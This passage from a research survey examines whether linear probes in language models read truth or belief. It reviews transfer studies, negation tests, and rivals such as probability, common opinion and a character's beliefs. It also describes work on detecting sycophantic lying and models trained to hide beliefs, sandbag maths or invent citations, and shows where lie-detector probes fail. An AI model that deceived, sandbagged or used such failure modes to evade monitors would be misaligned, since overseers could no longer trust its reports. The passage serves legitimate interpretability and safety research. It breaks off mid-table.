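share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one of Garg's simulations, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the type of data changed, because the new data contained less information. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the probe's share of the gap rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the probe recovered about the same share of the available information as before. In a transfer test, the score of a probe trained on the new subject is a practical stand-in for the ceiling.

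Marks and Tegmark reported much higher scores. In the two larger models, their supervised probes, like contrast-consistent search, exceeded 95% accuracy when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations. However, probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text were also accurate on the Spanish sentences, so the transfer is weak evidence that numbers and vocabulary share a truth direction.

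Probes trained on both affirmative and negated city sentences succeed at classifying negated Spanish sentences. This is better evidence, because neither probability nor wording can explain the result.

### Probes for correct answers transfer poorly

The main negative findings come from answer-correctness probes. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four Mistral and Llama 3 models give free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from trivia and maths to deciding whether a film review was positive. A linear probe then predicted whether each answer was correct.

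These probes worked best on the token that gives the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing that token instead of the end of the reply raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

Orgad and colleagues then applied each probe to the other nine datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this means little, because they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, which counted an inverted probe as a success. Transferred probes rarely beat a simple measure of the model's confidence, the lowest score it gave to any token of its answer. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as two collections of trivia or two tests of common sense. They conclude that models represent truthfulness in several "skill-specific" ways.

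A probe that only matches the confidence measure may still detect something besides confidence. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.7 can make mistakes on different answers, in which case combining them would beat either one. Still, the comparison removes most of the apparent evidence for a direction shared by all ten tasks.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained logistic regression probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, then compared the probes' directions. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other's data. The biology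 and maths probes did not transfer well to the other datasets.

Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh still gave much lower scores than training on the seventh. A more complex probe made of 16 small networks did no better. Even the best weighted combination of the other six directions, with weights chosen using labels from the seventh dataset, fell short. This is stronger evidence against a shared direction than the cosines are, because a direction shared by all seven tasks should have been roughly recoverable from the other six.

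The failure matters in practice. Azizian and colleagues tried to set thresholds that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on unseen datasets. The only method that reliably met this target accepted just 24% of correct answers.

A cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is not close to zero in a space this large, although they call the directions nearly orthogonal. Each activation in their main model has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The probes therefore probably share something, though it may not be truth.

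### How much of the dispute is about two kinds of probe?

These findings may not contradict those of Marks and Tegmark, because the studies measured different things. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude correct question-answering from their definition of truth, so they treat "What country is Paris in? France" as having no truth value.

An answer-correctness probe can do well by detecting how hard a question is. Orgad and colleagues also tried probes on the last token of the question, before Mistral-7B-Instruct had written anything. The AUROC was 0.76 on trivia, 0.82 on a test of gender bias and 0.72 on maths, where guessing would give 0.5. The margin over guessing was between half and three-quarters of what they got from the answer token. Trivia questions are often hard because they mention obscure people, and maths problems because they take many steps, so there is no reason to expect a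 probe that detects obscure names to work on maths.

The two kinds of probe should also score sincere mistakes differently. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a belief probe should give that answer a high score, and an answer-correctness probe should give it a low one. Even if answer-correctness probes for trivia and maths have different directions, the model may still represent its beliefs about both subjects along a single direction.

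Transfer tests also differ in how much changes between the training and test sets. Going from cities to companies changes the topic but not the task, since both sets consist of short sentences about well-known facts, while going from trivia to film reviews changes nearly everything.

This explains much of the dispute, but not all of it. Statement-truth probes also fail on some new statements, such as those that require counting.

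### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used questions followed by answers that they supplied, so the wrong answers weren't the model's own mistakes. Their probes still transferred badly at first. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, did little better than guessing on eight other datasets. They then collected 49 datasets and trained probes on 41 of them, keeping the eight test datasets and all similar tasks out of the training data. These are the accuracies for LLaMA2-7b-chat:

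| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The same eight | 69% | 70% |
| All datasets, including the eight | The same eight | 79% | 72% |

When probes trained on TruthfulQA were tested on the other datasets, accuracy fell by 28 points for logistic regression and 26 for difference of means (the paper's introduction gives 25). Training on 41 datasets recovered 15 and 20 points, respectively. For logistic regression, this is about 60% of what a probe gains when its training data also include the test datasets. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 65% accuracy, so the more widely trained probes were only slightly better than prompting. In Mistral-7b, the difference-of-means probe reached 77%.

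GPT-4's writing style can't explain most of the transfer between datasets. GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, while the correct ones came with the datasets, so a probe that detected its style would seem to transfer. But four of the eight test datasets are multiple-choice and come with their own wrong options, and the difference-of-means probe averaged 72% on those four and 69% on the others.

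It isn't clear why broad training helped Liu and colleagues but not Azizian and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that Azizian and colleagues had only six datasets to train on, since Liu and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as they added tasks. The readings also came from different parts of the model. Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and one three-quarters of the way through, while Liu and colleagues combined outputs from the attention modules of many layers. Only Azizian and colleagues tested the model's own answers, where the difficulty of the question can interfere with the readings.

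### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that both sides are partly right, because a model can have general truth directions and specialised ones at the same time. Ying and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
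| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | An incorrect verdict |

They added two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, they counted this as a lie. For comparison, they repeated the question with the same expert preferring the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the lie from the comparison just by detecting agreement.

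For *expectation-inverted lying*, they put true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell after a user's request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so they labelled false statements honest and true ones lies.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds | The two kinds of lying | about 0.55 |
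| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | about as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others. This is a broader test than moving from cities to companies, because facts about Peter Pan and facts about chromosomes are true for different reasons. But the researchers chose layer 33 because it gave the best average transfer among these same five kinds, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new data.

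Post-training, the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to have made sycophancy harder to detect. In a separate comparison, probes trained on the factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues treat the AUROCs of about 0.55 as failures to detect lying. For a probe that is supposed to read belief, these scores suggest that the request for dishonesty disrupted the readings. A model told to play a dishonest person can still represent Oranjestad as a city in Aruba. If the probe kept tracking this, it would score true statements above false ones, and its AUROC would be close to 0 because the labels are reversed.

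The jointly trained probe raises a more serious problem because, to do well in every domain, it has to score true statements higher in ordinary chats and false statements higher after the request for dishonesty. It therefore can't be tracking factual truth in both situations, or a belief that stays the same during role-play. It fits the experimenters' definition of honesty, which is useful for detecting lies but differs from both truth and belief.

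The sycophancy result is also ambiguous, because in some cases the model may have been persuaded rather than lying. A note from someone with a PhD is evidence, and the model changed its answer less often when it was more confident in the original, as a reasonable person would. In the cases where it was persuaded, a probe that reads belief should give the new answer a high score, which the experiment would count as an error.

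### Why nearly orthogonal directions can classify alike

Two probes can point in very different directions and still give almost identical scores, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A probe's weight on a direction with almost no variation barely affects its scores but still changes where the probe points.

In a simple example, each activation has only two numbers. Probe A adds them, so its weights are (1, 1). Probe B subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Their weight vectors are at right angles.

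| Statement | Activation | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| True | (1, −0.1) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| False | (−1, 0.1) | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| False | (−1, −0.1) | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Both probes classify every statement correctly, although the cosine between them is 0. Ying and colleagues therefore use a covariance-weighted version, the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*. For probes with weights a and b,

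similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Ordinary cosine uses the same formula without Σ. In the example, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second 0.01, so the similarity is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or 0.98.

The numerator, aᵀΣb, is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The similarity is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

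Each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 numbers, but in these experiments most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. Along the thousands of other directions, a probe's weights are mostly noise, which can hide a real similarity between probes. The ordinary cosine between probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical truth, even though probes transfer almost perfectly between those two. Across pairs of domains, ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.56), while covariance-weighted cosine accounted for 98%.

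Much of the R² of 0.98 follows from how the measure is defined, so it is less of a discovery about how models store truth than it sounds. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so another probe will do well to the extent that its scores agree with that probe's. The measure also can't predict transfer to a subject that has no labeled examples, because one of the two probes has to be trained on that subject.

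It does weaken part of the case made by Azizian and colleagues, because their low cosines don't show that different tasks have different truth directions. They also trained probes that use as few of the 3,584 numbers as possible, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different numbers. That is weak evidence too, because such a probe may pick any of several numbers that carry the same information. Neither problem affects their transfer tests, which directly measure how well a probe trained on one task ranks the answers in another, such as biology questions.

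### Removing truth directions to see what is left

To look for general and specialised directions separately, Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed directions from the activations. If v is a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (v·h)v

removes everything that a linear probe could read along v and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and remove its direction.
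2. Train another probe on what is left, remove its direction, and repeat.
3. Do the same for groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
4. Train probes on one domain at a time, using whatever information remains.

The first step gave a direction that was between 85% accurate (on logical truth) and 100% accurate (on a test in which the model hides insider trading). The next few directions also worked across all the domains. After the researchers removed the shared directions, the remaining ones were accurate in their own domain and close to guessing elsewhere. (The main text lists 14 shared directions and the appendix 22.)

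In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the others. The new probes were still almost perfect on their own kinds, so the erased information wasn't essential to them. But they now transferred to some domains and not others, which the researchers take as evidence of directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all. In a simple model fitted to the results, directions shared by three to six domains had the most weight.

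These experiments show that the activations contain several directions that separate the true and false items, but it is less clear that the specialised ones represent truth. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the claims, and its false ones may have quirks of wording that differ between datasets. Once the shared information is removed, such a quirk would look just like a specialised truth direction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain such features. Testing each domain with a classifier that uses only the wording, as Garg did for other datasets, would help to rule them out.

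They also tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted activations along each direction and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a plausible wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. On average, specialised directions raised the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, but if a representation of belief has to be something the model uses, as Herrmann and Levinstein propose, the general direction is a weaker candidate than the specialised ones, even though it transfers most widely. It may have lowered the odds because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the questions didn't involve.

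### Removing cues that come from the answer alone

Poor transfer can also come from the labels. If a model's wrong answers to trivia questions tend to be long, a probe may learn to detect length and then fail on a dataset where wrong answers are short. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this with a four-class labelling scheme. They added "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right.

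| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

They used equal numbers of all four combinations, so each kind of answer and each added word gets the label 1 half the time. As a result, neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label.

They trained small non-linear probes on TriviaQA alone and tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes to classify answers as correct or incorrect at the end of the answer. These are the AUROCs:

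| Model | Test set | Four-class probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes were better for Gemma and Llama, as we'd expect if they had learned cues that work only on TriviaQA. However, the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

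The scheme doesn't fully remove the length cue either. Suppose 70% of wrong answers are long and 70% of correct ones are short. A probe could then be right 70% of the time, without any information about correctness, by predicting the label 1 for a long answer followed by "False" or a short one followed by "True". A non-linear probe can easily learn this rule, and Bhandari and colleagues say they haven't ruled this out. A linear probe could learn it only if the model has already combined the two features. Their best-performing type of linear probe on TriviaQA transferred less well, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.70.

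The transfer is modest in absolute terms. An AUROC of 0.74 means the probe ranks about one pair in four wrongly. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, so the result is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills. The models have at most about 3 billion parameters, and probes may transfer better in larger ones.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that a probe can need more information to transfer than its results on its own dataset suggest. When they reduced Gemma's activations to 16 dimensions, a retrained probe kept 72% of its margin over guessing on TriviaQA, but it did no better than guessing on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

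### Can joint training support claims about unseen subjects?

A probe that works on every subject in its training data doesn't need a general truth direction. It may have found a sum of specialised ones. Suppose activations in domain d follow

h = μ_d + τ(g + s_d),

where τ is again 1 or −1 for true or false, g is a truth direction shared by all domains, and s_d is specific to one. If all these directions are at right angles, a difference-of-means probe trained equally on k domains finds

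w = 2(g + the average of the k specific directions).

The average scores of true and false statements differ by 4(|g|² + |s_d|²/k) in a domain the probe was trained on, but by only 4|g|² in a new one. If g is zero, the probe can still work in every training domain, but it will do no better than guessing in a new one.

The table shows AUROCs for two invented models, assuming bell-shaped scores. In one model, a fifth of the truth-related variance is shared across domains (|g|² = 1 and |s_d|² = 4), and in the other, none is (|g|² = 0 and |s_d|² = 5). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

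| Training data | Some shared truth | No shared truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, including the one tested | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One other domain | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Nine other domains | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The joint probe does almost equally well in both models. Only the tests on domains left out of the training tell them apart.

Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe only on domains it had trained on. They suggest that general directions might be sums of specialised ones, which would explain why the general direction didn't improve the model's answers. Azizian and colleagues built such a sum from seven separately trained probes, and it did about as well as a single probe trained on all seven datasets. They take this as evidence that the seven directions barely overlap, but the sum would also do well if the directions were aligned. The result does show that a joint probe can succeed without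 finding anything beyond the specialised directions.

The evidence for a shared representation of truth must therefore come from transfer to domains outside the training data. That evidence is good for the five kinds of truth in Ying and colleagues' study, because a probe trained on just one of them works on the others, but it is weak for sycophantic lying. The joint probe's success shows that a probe can detect sycophancy once a researcher has labelled examples of it, but gives little reason to expect that it would catch kinds of lie missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

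Liu and colleagues tested unseen tasks, with partial success, but their eight datasets covered only three tasks. Even if a probe passed on all three, it could still fail on many others. A probe that fails on 63% of all tasks still has a 5% chance of passing on three chosen at random. Testing thousands more statements from the same three tasks wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it is about the tasks nobody has tested.

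## What other than belief could produce stable readings?

A probe's reading can stay the same across rewording and translation because the probe tracks what the model believes, or because it tracks some other property of the claim, such as whether most people believe it or whether a character in the prompt does. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs statements for which they predict different readings.

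| What the probe tracks | Rewording and translation | Negation | Statements that separate it from belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| How probable the text is | Often passes | Usually fails | True statements in improbable text |
| How familiar the claim is | Passes | Fails | Famous fiction; obscure facts the model has learned |
| What most people think | Passes | Passes | Popular misconceptions the model rejects |
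| What a character thinks | Passes | Passes | Claims on which the character is wrong |
| What the prompt asks for | Passes | Often passes | Prompts that ask for a false answer |

### How probable the text is

Language models learn by predicting text, so their activations are bound to contain information about how probable a sentence is. We can turn each correlation r that Marks and Tegmark found between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B into the AUROC of a probe that measures only probability. If half the sentences are true and the scores follow bell curves with equal spread,

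AUROC = Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

| Sentences | Correlation with truth | AUROC from probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 | 0.00 |

A probe could be almost perfect on affirmative sentences by using only how probable the text is. This also explains why probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did well on the Spanish sentences. The correlations between probability and truth turn negative with "not" because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false.

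A probe that tracked only how probable a sentence is would get nearly every pair of negated Spanish sentences backwards, so probability can't explain the 99% accuracy of probes trained on both statements about cities and their negations. Probability could still explain the readings of probes trained only on affirmative sentences.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from probability without using "not". Their prompts contain a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by examples that obey it, so the model expects the next answer to be false as well. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words still ranked true answers above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.40. So probability remains a serious rival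 for some probes, but not for the better statement-truth probes.

### How familiar the claim is

True sentences usually link things that often appear together in the model's training data, so a probe might detect familiarity. A probe that detected only familiarity would fail the negation test, but familiarity could still distort the readings of a probe that passes.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The model can't have learned anything about either place, so it should have no belief about whether the sentence is true. Ordinary probes can only score a sentence on a scale from false to true, and they often classified such sentences confidently as one or the other. A probe could score this sentence 0.95 and its negation 0.05, and those readings would be consistent even though the model has no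 belief about either sentence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore built a probe with a third label, "neither". They trained three linear probes, each separating one label (true, false or neither) from the other two, and converted the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A calibration step on separate data then gives a set of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate. The probe also reads every token, since "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the country is named. Across 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it outperformed the two-way probes on both the subjects it was trained on and new ones.

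The paper concludes that models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. But every sentence labeled "neither" contains made-up names, so the third probe may just detect made-up names. A fairer test would use real towns too obscure for the model to have learned. The paper acknowledges that its invented sentences need further validation.

The same study found that the "true" and "false" directions aren't exact opposites, and took this as evidence that truth and falsehood don't share one axis. The training set-up alone could produce that result even if they do. If equal numbers of true, false and "neither" statements sit at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, truth and falsehood lie on a single axis. A difference-of-means probe for "true" against the rest then points along (1.5, −0.5), and one for "false" against the rest points along (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine is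 −0.8 rather than −1 because both probes also point away from the "neither" statements.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used this three-way method to test how easily the boundary around "true" moves. They kept the activations the same, relabelled some of the "neither" statements as true, and retrained the probe. In one version they relabelled statements with invented names, and in another they relabelled well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. As a control, they relabelled random noise. The table shows how many verdicts changed.

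| Subject | Invented names | Fiction | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

(For fictional word definitions, the paper's own counts give 9.0%.)

The largest change came when the probe had to call invented definitions true. Of the statements it had previously called true, 47% lost that label. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on familiarity than on wording. Their measurements partly support this. Sentences with invented names are close to true ones in activation space, while fiction forms a separate cluster much further away.

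The amount of relabelling also differed between datasets. The word set has 3,500 invented statements and 2,469 true ones, so the change more than doubled the "true" class. For cities, it added 1,752 invented statements to 2,768 true ones. This difference makes it hard to read the 40.6% as a pure measure of how fragile the model's representation is, though it can't explain everything, because the medical set had the smallest proportion of invented statements and still changed more than the city set. The experiment also changes the question put to the probe, so a flipped verdict doesn't mean that a belief has changed.

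### What most people think

Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could track while scoring well on the standard sentences. Some combine truth with another condition, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" or "true and socially acceptable to assert". Others are broader than truth, such as "true or asserted in textbooks". A few leave truth out, such as "accepted by the scientific community" or "believed by person X". The sentence "Paris is in France" has all of these properties.

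Doubtful labels can make a probe that tracks common belief score better than one that tracks truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the sentence that humans have five senses, which most people accept but which isn't clearly true. If it is labelled "true", the probe for common belief is more likely to match the label.

Negation doesn't reliably expose these properties. For any claim A, Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1. Let x be a statement and P the claim that people commonly believe it, and take A to be "x and P". A conjunction is false whenever at least one part is false, so "not A" is "not-x or not-P". Therefore

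Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1.

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| | Commonly believed | Not commonly believed |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| x is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose the probability that x is both true and commonly believed is 0.70, and the other three combinations of true or false and commonly believed or not have a total probability of 0.30. A probe that gave 0.70 and 0.30 as its two readings would look perfectly coherent because they add up to 1, even though the probability that x is true is 0.90. The same proof works if "commonly believed" is replaced with any property P, and it also works for "x or P".

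This is less of a concern for ordinary probes, because the identity requires the probe to detect "true and commonly believed" in the original sentence and "false or not commonly believed" in the negated one. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) could find a probe like that, since it only checks that paired readings add up to 1. A probe that detects the same property in both sentences would instead give the probability that not-x is true and commonly believed. If people who don't believe x believe not-x, that probability is 0.05, so the two readings add up to only 0.75 and the probe fails.

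Plain common opinion is harder to catch. Suppose a probe reads the average degree of belief among n people:

q(A) = (p₁(A) + … + pₙ(A)) / n.

An average of coherent opinions passes every coherence test. If each person's degrees of belief in A and not-A add up to 1, so do the averages. If nobody considers "A and B" more probable than A, the average for "A and B" can't be higher than the average for A. The lower limit for conjunctions carries over in the same way. Real people are less coherent than this, but a model could represent a coherent version of public opinion.

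Stable readings across paraphrase and translation don't rule out this rival explanation either, because people's opinions are also about Paris and France, not about particular sentences. Translation could help where speakers of two languages disagree, for example about a disputed border. But few test sentences concern such disagreements, and a probe that tracked worldwide opinion would give the same reading in both languages anyway.

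Popular misconceptions can help distinguish a probe for belief from a probe for common opinion. If the model rejects a misconception when asked in several ways, a belief probe should give it a low reading and a common-opinion probe a high one. Obscure facts also help, because most people have no opinion about, for example, whether Oranjestad is in Aruba, so a common-opinion probe should have little basis for classifying that sentence. Probes classify many such sentences correctly, which is evidence that they aren't just tracking popular opinion, though they could still be tracking what reference works state.

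### What a character thinks

CCS has no labels to tie it to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, in any pattern. Set the readings to p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = (1 − h − (1 − h))² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

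The first theorem holds whether h marks the questions whose answer is yes or the questions with an even number of letters. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any classification of the questions, another probe produces that classification with exactly the same loss.

The proofs show only that such probes exist. Training might never produce them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and which ones did so depended only on their random starting weights.

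In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge a more mundane explanation. The prompt ended with "positive" or "negative", so the probes may only have detected whether that word matched the one in Alice's opinion.

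Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's view of the test example. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes got the company texts wrong, as Alice would, while doing well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topics, so this effect is less general than the one with stated opinions.

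Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency requirements wouldn't be enough to identify a model's own beliefs. A capable model can simulate people's beliefs, and a simulated belief reverses under negation and stays the same under paraphrase, just as the model's own would. One reply is that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet, but neither side has counted the features.

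Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments because Alice's opinions didn't match the labels. But it would not rule out a probe that tracks the opinions of a character who agrees with the labels, such as a careful encyclopedia editor.

### What the prompt asks for

von Klinski and colleagues tested labelled probes against some of these rivals directly. They count as the model's *default belief* whatever it consistently states as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They then built tests in which the true answer is the wrong one by some other standard.

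In the test of a character's belief, the prompt gives the model a character with a private false belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the character to voice it. In the test of instruction-following, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The probe then scores "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A further test uses 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and puts correct answers and the persona's own false answers after the same persona prompt. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

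| Probe | Character's belief | Instruction-following | Persona answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain true and false statements | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

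The instruction-following scores are surprising because probes that separate truth from falsehood well elsewhere almost always scored a wrong answer in the required brackets higher than a correct answer in other brackets. A reading of belief has to distinguish a badly formatted answer from a false one, and these readings don't, even if "(13)" is a defective reply to that prompt.

The new probe also learned from plain facts, but its training included prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer. In those examples, the false answer follows the instruction, and the model assigns it over 99% of the probability. The probe was therefore almost certain to pass the tests of probability and instruction-following. Its score of 0.98 on persona answers is better evidence, because its training contained no such personas.

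Two problems remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the tests of probability, character's belief and instruction-following, but scored 0.17 on persona answers, so something not on the list must have caused the errors. The second problem is that von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly, so default belief, truth and expert opinion agree on every question, and the new probe could be tracking any of them.

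### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Researchers can also use training to separate what a model asserts from what it believes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. On addition problems that mention Bob, for example, the models accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

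The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that follows the model's output should switch to Bob's answers, but most didn't, at least in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. When trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it still reached an AUROC of 0.79. Following Bob would have given 0.53, and the practical ceiling was 0.87. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the output instead.

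This is good evidence that probes don't simply detect the answer the model is about to give. It is weaker evidence of belief, because getting Bob's answer sometimes requires the correct one. For example, the model has to work out a sum before it can add one to the first digit. That isn't true when the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, because Bob's answer depends only on whether the city's longitude is above zero. Logistic regression recovered 90% of the difference there, compared with 74% for addition, so the correct answer can persist even when Bob's answer doesn't depend on it.

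Because Alice is always right, a probe trained on her prompts could still be reading what Alice would answer rather than what the model believes. Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse and found that probes trained on Bob's answers didn't follow the model's output when moved to Alice's prompts. The model therefore seems to carry information about Bob's answers even when it is answering as Alice. If both sets of answers persist, persistence alone can't show which set the model believes.

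### Models with hidden beliefs

The closest thing to a direct test is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the falsehood, or have learned the answer as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

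The researchers therefore trained 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to hide something. Some treat the user as female, or as male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote instructions describing it, collected the model's responses, had another model edit them lightly, and trained on the edited responses without the instructions. The finished model refers in its written reasoning to what it is hiding, then denies it in its answer.

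The table compares three detectors on lies that models are prompted to tell and on these trained lies. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of lies labelled as lies and the share of honest answers labelled as honest, so guessing gives 0.50. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
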